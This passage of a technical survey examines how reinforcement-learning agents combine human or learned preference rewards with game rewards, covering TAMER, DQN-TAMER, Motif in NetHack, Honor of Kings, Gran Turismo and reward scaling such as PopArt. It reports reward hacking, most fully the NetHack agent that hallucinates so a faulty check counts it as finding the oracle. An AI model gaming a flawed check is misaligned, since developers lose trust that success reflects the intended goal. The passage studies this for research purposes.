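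Knox and Stone concluded that a method works better the more directly it affects which action the agent chooses, and worse the more it affects the update of Q, the agent's estimates of its actions' values. Human approval is useful because it leads the agent to try good actions early. Reward shaping does this only indirectly, by first changing Q. Action biasing influences the choice immediately, and the agent still learns accurate values from the task reward.

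In Mountain Car, added approval can distort those values. Suppose λ is 2 and predicted approval averages 0.6 per step while the agent drives well. Each step then yields −1 + 1.2 = +0.2, so the agent gains by delaying its arrival at the top. The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) reports that human feedback tends to be positively biased, which makes this risk realistic. The same distortion can't explain the cart pole result, because that task already rewards long episodes and a positive bias would push in the same direction.

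Q augmentation was the only method whose weight on human feedback did not decay, so its middle place in the ranking may reflect lasting human influence as well as interference with the update. Reward shaping's weight did decay, and it still came last, which supports Knox and Stone's explanation. The cart-pole result, however, rests on a single approval model, which one of them had trained.

### A different ranking in Pac-Man and Frogger

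In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) compared three of these methods in small versions of two arcade games, whose rewards are more like a real game engine's. Their Pac-Man agent earned 500 points for clearing the board and 10 for each pellet, and lost 500 for being caught and 1 for each unit of time. A program acted as the trainer, so they could vary how often it gave feedback and how often the feedback was right.

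Control sharing had the lowest average in all eight comparisons. Action biasing beat reward shaping in all eight, but usually by less than the variation between runs. With perfect feedback after every action in Pac-Man, action biasing scored 0.58, reward shaping 0.54 and control sharing 0.34, on a scale where 0 is the agent without feedback and 1 is the maximum. So acting on approval directly does not always work better than reward shaping. Control sharing uses only one source for each decision, whereas in action biasing a large difference in expected points can override a weak human opinion.

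Action biasing was easier to set up than reward shaping. Griffith and colleagues tried values of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for each piece of feedback and kept the one that earned the most task reward under perfect feedback. The best value for action biasing was 100 in both games. For reward shaping, it was 100 in Pac-Man but only 1 in Frogger. Both games give 500 points for success and take away 500 for failure, so the size of the game's rewards was a poor guide to the right weight for reward shaping.

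An important difference is what the human signal has to compete with. Action biasing prefers action a to action b when

λ[h(s, a) − h(s, b)] > Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)

The right-hand side is the difference in expected return between two actions in the same situation. Luck that affects both actions equally doesn't change this difference, except through errors in Q. In the earlier 1,000-step example, luck gave the total points a standard deviation of 14.5, but the expected returns of two actions may differ by less than a point. A separate approval model also never has to learn from those noisy totals. Combining the signals when the agent chooses an action can therefore help if noise would otherwise hide the preference signal.

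Griffith and colleagues' own method, Advise, removes the weight altogether. It treats each judgement as a label, "right" or "wrong", that is correct with probability C. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is optimal, considered separately from the other actions, is

C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

With C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, this is about 94%. The full method also uses the labels on the other actions. It then multiplies the resulting probabilities by the agent's own estimates, from experience, of how likely each action is to be best. Advise had the highest average in six of the eight comparisons, but it needs an agent that can estimate its own uncertainty.

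### Separate networks in DQN-TAMER

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, carried action biasing over to deep learning. One neural network, a deep Q-network or DQN, learns action values from the task reward. A second network learns to predict human feedback. The two never share an update, and the agent combines them only when it acts, by taking the action with the highest

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h H(s, a)

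where H is the predicted feedback. Both weights start at 1, and α_h shrinks by a factor of 0.9999 at every step. It halves after about 6,900 steps and reaches 1% after about 46,000, so the agent ends up following the task reward alone.

They compared DQN-TAMER with three other agents: a plain DQN, an agent that learned only from feedback, and a DQN with the feedback added to its reward. In an 8 × 8 maze, the program gave +1 for reaching the goal and −0.01 for each step. A simulated observer gave +1 for a move that brought the agent closer to the goal and −1 for any other move. When this feedback arrived immediately, adding it to the reward improved on the plain DQN. When 70% of it arrived one or two steps late, the improvement disappeared. DQN-TAMER learned faster than the others and reached better final results.

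Late feedback is harmful when the agent credits it to the wrong action. DQN-TAMER's feedback network corrected for this by spreading each piece of feedback over the last few actions, but the addition method, as Arakawa and colleagues describe it, did not. The comparison therefore does not show how much of DQN-TAMER's advantage came from keeping feedback separate from the reward. Testing a version that corrected for the delay and then added predicted feedback to the reward would have separated the two effects.

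The human signal in the maze was also large relative to the task reward, whereas in games it is usually small. One disapproval reduced the addition agent's reward by as much as 100 steps did. The observer ignored walls when measuring distance, so it would disapprove of a necessary detour. A small weight on the feedback would have limited this damage, but the comparison added the feedback to the task reward without weighting it.

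Arakawa and colleagues also stopped the feedback after 30 episodes, to imitate a person who leaves. The agent that learned only from feedback stagnated, while DQN-TAMER kept improving through the task reward. All the feedback was simulated, except in a demonstration with a small robot car that read a person's facial expressions. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* questions whether a distance rule represents real people, whose feedback changes over time and depends on how well the agent is already doing. In 2019, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues wrote in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that how to combine the two sources of reward effectively was still an open question.

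### Guidance or part of the goal

These studies assume that the task reward defines success and that the person knows something about how to earn it. Knox and Stone write that the approval model "provides guidance but not an objective". In the 2009 experiments they told trainers to aim for the highest task reward, so the trainers had no separate goal that the agent could neglect. Griffith and colleagues' simulated trainer approved of whichever action was optimal for the game. Where several actions were equally good, they subtracted 10 points from all but one, so that only one action would be optimal and the trainer would approve of that one.

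In the original 2008 TAMER paper, Knox and Stone gave the agent no task reward. They defined behaviour as correct if and only if the trainer deemed it correct, and noted that the right policy can depend on a particular person's preferences. When they later restored the task reward, it alone defined success, and trainers could only help the agent succeed sooner.

If the preference is part of the goal, the decay that protects the task reward also removes the preference. In the earlier example, natural play reduced the score by 20 points per episode, and the objective favoured it only when λ was above 10. If the developer starts with λ = 20 and multiplies it by 0.98 after each episode, it falls below 10 after 35 episodes. From then on, the objective favours frantic play, so an agent that returns to it is optimising the objective correctly. By episode 500, λ is below 0.001.

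Action biasing makes this reversal especially complete because it leaves the agent's value estimates based only on points. Once the bias has faded, the agent chooses actions by those estimates and has no remaining reason to play naturally. The natural style may survive if it loses no points, or if the agent has stopped exploring and never discovers that frantic play scores higher. The Mountain Car results suggest that early guidance can have lasting effects, but in that task the guidance and the reward favored the same behavior. These studies scored their agents on task reward, so a method that erased a trainer's preferences would not have scored lower for it.

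In 2012, Knox and Stone also tried a more selective way of setting the weight, for trainers who step in while the agent is already learning. The human influence rises in situations similar to those where the person recently gave feedback, which keeps a trainer's opinion about one part of the task from affecting parts the trainer never judged. Three runs per condition were too few for statistical significance, but all the guided agents did better than Sarsa alone. However, the influence decays to zero everywhere once the person stops training the agent, which is when a developer would need the preference to last.

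To keep the preference, the developer has to hold λ above zero to the end of training or reduce the engine reward's share instead. A constant λ is easy to use with action biasing, but a reward model trained on comparisons does not fit the method as neatly as TAMER's approval does. TAMER assumes that approval already reflects an action's later consequences. A model trained on clips scores each step, and the agent has to add up those scores to find out where an action leads. It therefore needs a second action-value function, Qʰ, for the preference return, alongside Qᵉ for the engine return, and it would take the action with the highest

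Qᵉ(s, a) + λQʰ(s, a)

If both functions describe the same policy, this sum is the action value of the mixed reward e + λh. Separate estimates, like separate value heads, can make the preference easier to learn, but they do not change which style scores highest under the objective.

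## What do agents do when a learned preference reward is added to the game's own reward?

An agent trained on both rewards can play in a way that neither reward produces alone. The most detailed example comes from NetHack, a game in which the player explores randomly generated dungeon levels, fights monsters and has to start again after dying. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained some agents on the game score, some on a learned preference reward and some on a weighted sum of the two. The preferences came from a language model, not people, so the experiments can show how the two kinds of reward interact but not whether people would like the result.

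### How Motif builds a preference reward

About 10% to 20% of NetHack screens show a short message, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" Klissarov and colleagues collected screens from agents at different stages of training and drew 500,000 pairs. They used the language model Llama 2, in its 70-billion-parameter version, to pick which message in each pair showed better play, with the option of picking neither. They gave it only the two messages, not the map or the agent's actions.

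They fitted a reward model to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, treating each message as a clip one step long. They then subtracted the mean from the model's scores, divided by the standard deviation and applied one more formula:

h = s(m) / N(m)³ if s(m) is at or above the median, and h = 0 otherwise

Here s(m) is the normalised score of message m, and N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode. The threshold removes the lower half of the scores to reduce noise from the language model's mistakes. The division makes a message worth an eighth as much the second time it appears and 1/27 as much the third time. Because 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … adds to about 1.2, an agent that triggers one message forever earns only about 20% more than an agent that triggers it once.

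The division by repeats was essential. Without it, the agent kept seeking armour and weapons in endless loops, because the language model favoured messages about these objects even though the agent's set of actions didn't let it use them. The language model's preferences also mattered, since a version that valued every message at 1 was not competitive with the full method.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the learned preference reward and the game's own reward. Klissarov and colleagues set the preference weight to 0.1. They set the game weight to 0.1 when the game reward was the score, and to 10 in tasks where the only game reward was for reaching a distant goal.

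### How the three agents played

The score-only agent hurried down the dungeon because the game gives points for reaching new levels and for the gold found there. Monsters become more dangerous with depth, so this is risky for an inexperienced character. The preference-only agent killed more monsters, gained more experience levels and stayed alive longer. The combined agent also learned to fight well, but used that skill to go deeper and collect more gold. It got the highest score of the three but died sooner than the preference-only agent. Both rewards visibly affected its play, so neither drowned out the other at these weights.

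The preference-only agent also outscored the agent trained on the score itself. Klissarov and colleagues suggest this is because the language model favours events that usually lead to something good, such as a door opening. The agent is then rewarded when the door opens and does not have to learn from later points that opening it was useful. Such a reward works somewhat like a value function, which is also how Knox and Stone thought of human approval.

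However, the preferences were tied to the score, because the default prompt told the language model to prefer agents that maximise it, and listed killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs as examples. When Klissarov and colleagues left out that instruction, the preference-only agent still performed well, but markedly less so. The preference reward was therefore partly a more learnable version of the same goal. Preferences for a style of play that lowers the score would be a harder test.

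In NetHack, for example, the player starts with a pet that helps in fights, but killing the pet earns points and leaves more monsters for the agent to kill for points. The score-only agent killed its pet 99.4% of the time. An agent trained with the preference reward killed its pet 33.4% of the time, give or take 25 percentage points, yet scored higher.

The preference reward would do little to protect the pet once the game score is added to it. Messages about kicking a kitten are among the lowest-ranked, but the threshold turns their negative values into zeros. The agent then receives no direct penalty for hurting the pet, while the game score still rewards killing it. Raising λ would not create a penalty, because it would multiply zero. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold discards this part of the reward's meaning to reduce noise.

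### Misalignment by composition

In another NetHack task, the agent received a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. An agent trained on this reward alone made no progress. The combined agent succeeded in about 30% of episodes, but Klissarov and colleagues found that it almost never left the first level.

The agent had learned to hallucinate the oracle. It survived for thousands of steps until it met a yellow mold, whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed it and ate the corpse. While a character is hallucinating, NetHack displays monsters as other creatures, so the agent stayed near a monster without attacking until it looked like the oracle. The program that awarded the 50 points checked only whether a nearby character looked like the oracle.

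Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, meaning that two rewards each produce aligned behaviour alone but misaligned behaviour together. The preference reward taught the agent to survive and fight, which enabled it to exploit the faulty check. But the check would have rewarded any agent for the same trick. The goal reward looked harmless on its own because the agent trained on it was too weak to find the flaw. More capable agents might find such a flaw without a second reward.

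The agent's behaviour was reward hacking, not swamping, because the preference reward had a large effect. The clearest evidence comes from a test in which Klissarov and colleagues reworded the prompt and left the goal reward unchanged. The new prompt asked for almost the same judgement, but called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions" and told the language model to comment on its uncertainty. The combined agent then went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle. If the goal reward had swamped the preference reward, a small change in the preferences would have made no difference.

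The preference reward guides the agent's early learning even though the goal reward is far larger. With a weight of 10, finding the oracle earns 500, while a new message that scores one standard deviation above average earns 0.1, so the agent would need 5,000 such messages to match one success. But until the agent first succeeds, the goal reward is zero in every episode and contributes nothing to the gradient. Once the agent has found a way to collect the 500, the goal reward can outweigh almost everything else. The hallucinating agent refrained from attacking, even though the preference reward favours messages about killing monsters.

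Klissarov and colleagues corrected the faulty check by counting a success only if the agent was not hallucinating. Changing λ would not have corrected it. With the corrected check, the combined agent could still solve the task, though less often.

### Passive play without an engine penalty

A learned reward can also produce behavior that looks like swamping when there is no engine reward at all. Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on *Montezuma's Revenge* without any game reward, and the game's score does not punish death. The people who compared clips tried to help the agent by marking down clips in which it died, and the resulting learned reward made the agent passive. A developer who saw the same passivity in an agent with a large engine penalty for dying might conclude that the penalty had drowned out everything else.

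Other well-meant judgements in the same experiments also misled agents. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball and collecting an easy hit after the restart. In games that require exploration, the annotator preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, and the agent then got stuck in unproductive, repetitive behaviour. Each of these preferences may look sensible in a 1.7-second clip, but an agent that adds up the resulting rewards over a whole game can find a strategy the annotators didn't want.

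Part of the difficulty is that comparisons convey the sizes of rewards poorly, so the annotators could not indicate how many points a death should subtract. In *Q\*bert*, where the agent scores by covering tiles, the reward learned from human comparisons did not distinguish between covering one tile and two in a short clip, but it still matched the game's score well over 1,000 steps.

Errors in the size of a preference reward matter more in a mixed objective, because the size determines how many points the agent will give up for it. Suppose people consider an unfair kill ten times as bad as a clumsy move, but the reward model penalises them by 2 and 1. Then no single weight λ makes both penalties right. If λ is set correctly for clumsy moves, the penalty for unfair kills is a fifth of what it should be. If λ is five times larger, the penalty for unfair kills is right, but the penalty for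 clumsy moves is five times too large, and the agent will sacrifice too many points to avoid them.

### Human comparisons in a navigation simulator

Nayak and colleagues added a reward learned from human comparisons to a task reward in an off-road navigation simulator, not a commercial game. The simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They normalised both rewards at each step, then added them with a weight of 0.2 on the learned reward. The robot reached its goal in 77.5% of runs, compared with 67.5% for a robot trained on the task reward alone. Its average path was almost the same length (10.92 compared with 11.02).

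The sample was small. The researchers describe 30 runs per method across four scenes. Even if that means 30 runs in each scene, or 120 per method, the difference of 10 percentage points has a standard error of almost 6 points, so it is less than two standard errors from zero.

They also compared four ways of fitting the reward model. The people who compared runs had ticked reasons for their choices, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness", and some versions of the model also learned to predict these reasons. Some versions included a penalty for rewards that were large or changed abruptly between steps. Three annotators then judged matched pairs of runs without knowing which policy had produced each run. The table shows how often the robot succeeded under each policy and how often the annotators chose that policy's runs.

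| Reward model fitted to | Success, λ = 0.1 | Success, λ = 0.2 | Chosen, λ = 0.1 | Chosen, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Comparisons, with the penalty | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Comparisons and reasons, with the penalty | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

A reward model fitted only to comparisons gave no improvement over the task reward's 67.5%, and annotators chose the agent's runs less often when the model's weight was doubled. With the penalty included, doubling the weight made them choose the agent's runs more often. A developer who raised the weight λ because people disliked an agent could therefore make the agent worse if the reward model was poorly fitted. With three annotators and four scenes, these differences are suggestive at best.

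The study also provides little evidence about rewards that conflict. Nayak and colleagues' task reward already penalized jerky control and getting close to obstacles. The annotators wanted smooth paths and safe distances, so the human reward mostly reinforced what the task reward already encouraged, and the robot could satisfy the annotators without giving up success.

### A human reward that took over in Honor of Kings

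A reward meant to benefit people can also drown out the reward for winning. In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents to be good teammates in *Honor of Kings*, where two teams of five fight each other. They asked 30 players what they wanted from a match. The most popular answer was a high "most valuable player" score for themselves, ahead of winning. Players also wanted to take part in the action, have more highlight moments and collect more resources.

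Gao and colleagues rewarded the agent when its partner achieved these four goals. They specified the goals directly instead of learning them from comparisons, so this was not a preference reward in the usual sense. They started with an agent that played at the level of the top 1% of players and continued training it with the human reward added at a weight of 2. A program trained to play like people stood in for the human partner.

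When Gao and colleagues simply added the two objectives, the agent followed its partner around for the entire match. This helped the partner take part in fights and have highlight moments, but the team won far fewer games. Gao and colleagues think the agent was getting credit for things it had not caused, because a competent partner often achieves these goals without help.

Their remedy was to measure what the partner would have achieved anyway. They first trained a value function, V₀ʰ, to predict the partner's return when playing alongside the original agent. The benefit of an action is then

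Δ(s, a) = E[Gʰ | s, a] − V₀ʰ(s)

where Gʰ is the partner's return. They encouraged the agent to help only through actions with a positive Δ. During this training, the agent also spent half its games in teams without the simulated human, to preserve its ability to win.

The modified agent won only slightly fewer simulated games than the original, and it improved most of the partner's goals more than the agent that followed its partner everywhere. It would therefore probably score higher on the plain sum of winning and human goals that the following agent was trained to maximise. If so, constant following was not the best way to maximise that sum, and the learning algorithm had failed to find the better policy. This fits Gao and colleagues' explanation, because rewards that the partner earns whatever the agent does add noise to the agent's updates.

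They then tested the modified agent with 15 players from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30%. Compared with the original agent, it raised the stronger players' average score for the most valuable player award from 8.86 to 10.28 and their highlights per game from 0.53 to 0.87. The stronger players' win rate fell from 52% to 46.7%, and the weaker players' from 34% to 30%. Each person played 20 matches. If those were split equally between the two agents, each win rate is based on 150 games, and neither fall exceeds one standard error of the difference. The win rate also fell slightly in the simulated tests, which had 10,000 games per agent, so the fall is probably real. The players still rated the modified agent higher overall, so they either didn't notice the small loss of wins or accepted it for a better partner.

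### Preferences that set the engine weights in Gran Turismo

A developer can avoid adding a second reward by using preferences to choose the weights on the engine's own measurements. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) did this in the racing simulator *Gran Turismo 7*. The reward was a weighted sum of features such as progress along the track, overtaking and collisions. They learned one or two of the weights from comparisons between drives and kept the others fixed.

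They compared the usual cross-entropy loss with a new one, which tries to maximise the average of

y tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

Here G₁ and G₂ are the returns of two drives, y is +1 if the first is preferred and −1 if the second is, and α controls how sensitive the formula is to differences in return. Tanh levels off at −1 and +1, so when the reward strongly favours the drive labelled worse, small changes to the weights barely alter that pair's contribution and the pair has little influence on training. Training with cross-entropy keeps adjusting the weights to fit such a pair, even if its label is mistaken or the available features can't explain it.

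The two losses produced very different weights on progress from the same 1,429 comparisons, in which the preferred drive was the one with the shorter lap time. Cross-entropy lowered the weight from its default of 1 to 0.5, where the opposing effects of misclassified and correctly classified pairs roughly cancelled out. The new loss raised it to 7. Agents trained with weights of 0.5, 1 and 7 had average best lap times of 277.7, 276.0 and 270.7 seconds, respectively. Between the lowest and highest weights, progress became 14 times as important relative to the fixed features, and lap times fell by 2.5%.

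The same approach also changed driving style. When the comparisons favoured aggressive driving, the new loss raised the overtaking weight from 0.5 to 2.7 and removed almost all of the collision penalty. When they favoured timid driving, it removed the reward for overtaking and raised the collision penalty from 0.5 to 2.4. The aggressive agent collided and left the track far more often than the timid one, but finished in better positions. However, it did not attempt significantly more overtakes than the default agent, and it finished no higher.

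The method leaves no separate preference reward for the engine's reward to drown out, but it works only for qualities the engine already measures. It could not represent a preference for driving that looks elegant if no feature recorded elegance. Muslimani and colleagues generated all their *Gran Turismo* labels from lap times and driving statistics, so the results do not show how well the method handles people's judgements of racing style.

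*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) uses preferences to choose between whole reward functions. A language model writes several candidates, and the system keeps those that agree best with previously collected preferences. It trains an agent on each, and a model that can interpret video compares the agents in pairs. A person then gives feedback on the top-ranked agent. Here too, the preferences decide which reward the agent receives, and the agent never balances them against the game's reward.

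### How much direct evidence of swamping is there?

Few studies have measured swamping in games under controlled conditions. A convincing experiment would add a reward learned from human comparisons to a game's reward, vary λ and have people judge the results. The table shows how closely the main studies match this design.

| Study | Source of the second reward | Combined with a game or task reward? | Weights compared | Outcome measured |
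|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klissarov and colleagues | Language model's comparisons | Yes, in NetHack | Several weights on the score | Game score |
| Nayak and colleagues | Human comparisons | Yes, in a navigation simulator | λ = 0.1 and 0.2 | Success, path and choices of three annotators |
| Gao and colleagues | Goals specified from a player survey | Yes, in *Honor of Kings* | Main tests at 2 | Wins, partner's goals and players' ratings |
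| Muslimani and colleagues | Lap times and driving statistics | No, preferences set the engine weights | Learned weights against defaults | Driving statistics |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Human and program-generated comparisons | No | None | Game score |

The closest thing to a test of λ is by Klissarov and colleagues, who varied the weight on the game score and left the preference reward in place. Raising the score weight tenfold has the same effect on which policy is best as cutting λ to a tenth. The combined agent scored best when the two weights were about equal, at around 0.1. As the score weight rose further, the agent's score tended to fall, until it was no better than that of an agent trained on the score alone.

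The result is consistent with swamping. The preference reward improved the agent considerably when the weights were balanced, but this benefit disappeared when the score had a much larger weight. With a very large weight on the score, the objective is almost the same as the score, so the agent trained with balanced weights would do better on that objective than the agent trained to optimize it. The learning algorithm therefore failed to find a policy that was better by the objective it was optimizing, probably because the preference reward no longer had enough influence to guide it there.

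The test is inconclusive for two reasons. Increasing one weight also makes the total reward larger, which can disrupt learning by itself. Separating the two effects would require training score-only agents at each of the same weights. The test also tracked only the game score, and agents with equal scores can play very differently, so the results don't show whether the combined agent went back to rushing down the dungeon and killing its pet as the score weight rose.

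## Does putting the rewards on a common scale solve the problem?

Putting the two rewards on a common scale can keep noise in the engine reward from hiding the preference reward, but it cannot establish how many points people would give up for the play they prefer. Researchers have applied scaling to the reward, the return, the value function's target and the policy update. In some of these places, scaling changes which behaviour scores highest, while in others it only makes the existing objective easier to learn.

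### Clipping and standardising the reward

The simplest method is clipping, which replaces any reward above 1 with 1 and any reward below −1 with −1:

r′ = max(−1, min(1, r))

The 2015 version of DQN clipped rewards so that one set of training parameters would work across many Atari games. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that the agent then maximises how often rewards arrive, regardless of their size. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a pellet worth 25 points and a ghost worth up to 1,600 both become 1. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) adds that clipping makes some games, such as *Bowling* and *Skiing*, impossible to solve.

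Clipping would cut the *Horizon* agent's penalty for dying from 500 to 1, only twice the penalty for an open weapon menu. It would change nothing in the earlier 1,000-step example, where no reward exceeds 1 and the points dominate because there are so many of them.

Christiano and colleagues standardised their learned reward instead:

hₜ = c(uₜ − μ) / σ

Here uₜ is the reward model's raw output, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation, and c is the spread they wanted (1 for robots and 0.05 for Atari). They chose 0.05 so that they could keep the learning rate and entropy bonus they used with the real game score. The entropy bonus is a small reward for varied actions, so even an agent with one main reward has a second signal to balance against it. They also standardised the outputs of each of three networks before averaging them, so that a network with large outputs wouldn't dominate.

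With 700 human comparisons per task, agents trained on this reward nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. These agents received no engine reward, so the result shows that standardised preferences can train an agent alone, but not that they would still have enough influence when combined with engine rewards.

### Scaling each return separately

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on a mixture of rewards, adding a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations to the scores of six Atari games that are hard to explore. To compute the bonus, they trained one network to copy the outputs of a second network whose parameters were random and fixed. The bonus was the size of the first network's error, which is large in situations the agent has rarely seen.

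The bonus varies greatly between games and over time, so they divided it by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its returns. They also gave the value network two heads, one for the game return and one for the bonus return, and combined the advantages with fixed weights:

b′ₜ = bₜ / SD(Gᵇ)

Aₜ = 2Aₜᵉ + Aₜᵇ

The agent averaged 8,152 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 2,497 for PPO without the bonus. In *Venture*, it averaged 1,859 points, compared with 0 for PPO. The two scored about the same in *Gravitar* and *Solaris*. The bonus therefore helped, but Burda and colleagues reported no run without the scaling, so the scaling's contribution is unknown.

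When both returns stopped at the end of a game, two value heads did no better than one, which the researchers had not expected. Separate heads were useful because they let the two returns follow different rules. The best agents had a discount factor of 0.999 for the score and 0.99 for the bonus. The bonus return also continued past the end of a game, so that the agent would not avoid risky exploration just because it might die. The score return had to stop there, or the agent could have collected an early reward, died on purpose and repeated the cycle.

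After scaling the rewards, Burda and colleagues still had to choose the weights of 2 and 1, which did not suit every situation. To finish the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent must save two keys for the last two doors, but using them on nearer doors earns points immediately. The agent rarely saved them, and Burda and colleagues concluded that the bonus for doing so was too small to make up for the lost points.

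### Normalising what the value function predicts

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed a method called PopArt, which leaves the rewards alone and scales the targets that the value function learns to predict. The network learns a normalised value n(s), and the program converts it back to the original units:

V(s) = σn(s) + μ, where n(s) = w·φ(s) + b

Here φ(s) is the output of the network's last hidden layer, w and b are the parameters of its final layer, and μ and σ are a running mean and standard deviation of the targets. A change in μ or σ would shift the predictions for every situation, including those that were already correct. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the final layer at the same moment:

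w_new = (σ / σ_new)w

b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new) / σ_new

Suppose n(s) is 0.5, μ is 10 and σ is 4, so the predicted value is 12. If a large reward raises μ to 20 and σ to 8, the prediction would jump to 24 without the adjustment. The adjustment changes n(s) to −1, which keeps the prediction at 12. In a small regression test, an occasional target was about 64 times larger than the rest. After each such target, a version without the adjustment made large errors on ordinary inputs.

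On 57 Atari games, van Hasselt and colleagues compared a clipped variant of DQN with an unclipped one that used PopArt. PopArt did at least as well on 32 games, and the median difference in score was 0.4%. Its main effect was to make gradient lengths more similar across games. Typical lengths ranged over more than six orders of magnitude with neither clipping nor PopArt, and over less than two with PopArt.

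The agents also played differently. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts, which earned the clipped agent no more reward than pellets. In *Time Pilot*, the PopArt agent went straight for a valuable mothership and moved on to the next level. It scored less in the long run than the clipped agent, which shot at anything that moved. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that a discount factor of 0.99 made both agents too short-sighted to compare the two strategies.

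For a mixed objective, a developer can give each reward its own value head and normalise each head's target. In the 1,000-step example, a single head could leave out the preference with almost no increase in error, but with separate normalised heads, leaving it out would raise the error as much as leaving out the points. The program then converts both predictions back to their original units, so the objective stays the same.

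Better predictions can greatly reduce the luck that obscures the preference. In the earlier case, where natural and frantic play score equally well, the agent needed 420 episodes in each style to detect the preference. Suppose it commits to a style in one early decision, and its value heads correctly predict how that decision affects both returns. If the advantage uses actual points for 20 steps and predictions after that, the luck has a standard deviation of about 2 instead of 14.5, and the agent needs about 8 episodes in each style.

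Schaul and colleagues found evidence that balance between heads can matter. They divided each head's prediction errors by a σ computed from that head's rewards and returns:

σ² = Var(r) + Var(γ)E[G²]

The discount factor γ varies in this formula because it is treated as 0 on the last step of an episode. With a single head, the scaling made no meaningful difference on the 57 games, probably because Adam and earlier tuning already compensated for the differences in scale. Another agent had ten heads, one for each combination of five discount factors with clipped or unclipped rewards. Scaling improved this agent's scores substantially, and without it the agent did about as well as the single-head one. Each game was run only once, but the results are consistent with Burda and colleagues' finding that two heads gave no benefit by themselves.

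Munn and colleagues note that PopArt corrects differences in scale but does not remove the interference between competing rewards.

### Scaling the policy update

Another approach is to divide each reward's advantage by its own standard deviation before adding them:

A = Aᵉ / SD(Aᵉ) + λAʰ / SD(Aʰ)

Zargarbashi and colleagues and the later robot studies used this scaling. *GDPO* (2026) does something similar for language models, normalising each reward within a group of responses. Munn and colleagues deliberately avoid it, because it erases the relative sizes of the rewards. They divide every advantage by the standard deviation of the sum:

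Âᵏ = [Aᵏ − mean(Aᵏ)] / SD(A¹ + A² + …)

When a developer sets the engine rewards by hand, scaling each one separately discards the ratios the developer chose. The size of a learned preference reward is arbitrary, so rescaling it loses little. A sensible compromise is to scale all the engine rewards as one group against the preference reward, which keeps the ratios within the group.

Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, remove reward weights altogether. The developer instead limits how far each reward may move the policy in one update. The agent learns a separate action value Qₖ for each reward k and uses it to build an improved policy:

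qₖ(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) exp(Qₖ(s, a) / ηₖ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The temperature ηₖ controls how strongly the improved policy qₖ favours high-valued actions. The algorithm sets ηₖ to keep the average KL divergence between qₖ and the old policy, a measure of how much they differ, within a limit εₖ. It then fits a single new policy to all the improved ones, with a further limit on the total change. If a developer doubles all the rewards of one kind, Qₖ and ηₖ both double, so their ratio and the update stay the same.

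If an agent chooses between two actions, each with a probability of 50%, and both rewards have a limit of 0.01, each reward can raise the probability of the action it favours to about 57%, whether that action is worth 1 point more or 1,000. If the rewards favour different actions, the two changes cancel. If the developer then raises the preference's limit to 0.04, the preference can raise the probability of its action to about 64%, and averaging the two improved policies gives that action a probability of 53.5%. In a game with many situations, a reward still has more effect on decisions where more of that reward is at stake, because the limit applies to the average over situations.

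Abdolmaleki and colleagues report that, in a standard test problem, the method found every policy that can't be improved on one reward without losing on another. It also outperformed weighted sums on several simulated and real robot tasks. They argue that the limits are easier to choose than reward weights because the developer doesn't need to know the size of each reward. But a limit doesn't determine how much of one reward to give up for another. A developer who would accept losing 20 points for natural play, but not 200, can't derive the right εₖ from that judgement.

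### The 1,000-step example on a common scale

Dividing each reward by its spread affects the objective in the same way as leaving the points alone and multiplying the preference reward by the ratio of the two spreads. Separate scaling is therefore a rule for choosing λ, and the value it gives depends on which spread the developer measures. The table shows the result without discounting.

| What the developer measures | Spread of points | Spread of preference | Equivalent λ |
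|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at each step | 0.46 | 0.032 | 14.5 |
| Total reward per episode | 14.5 | 1 | 14.5 |
| Returns from all steps, pooled | 87 | 1 | 87 |

At a λ of 14.5, points and preference each supply half the variance of the episode totals. After PPO's usual division by the joint standard deviation, a liked and a disliked episode differ by 1.41, up from 0.14. When both styles score equally well, the agent needs about 2 episodes in each style, instead of 420, to learn which one people like.

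The pooled figure is larger because an agent with 1,000 steps left will score far more points than one with 10 steps left. This predictable difference inflates the measured spread even though it has nothing to do with how well the agent plays. At the resulting λ of 87, the preference would supply 97% of the variance between episodes, so it would now drown out the points.

The first two rows agree only because luck at one step is independent of luck at the next. Suppose the preference model scored every step and the developer standardised both rewards per step. An agent whose style was one standard deviation better at every step would gain 1,000 over a 1,000-step episode, while the total of the standardised points would have a spread of only about 32. Giving both rewards equal spread at each step can therefore give a lasting trait, such as style, a far larger effect than the developer intended.

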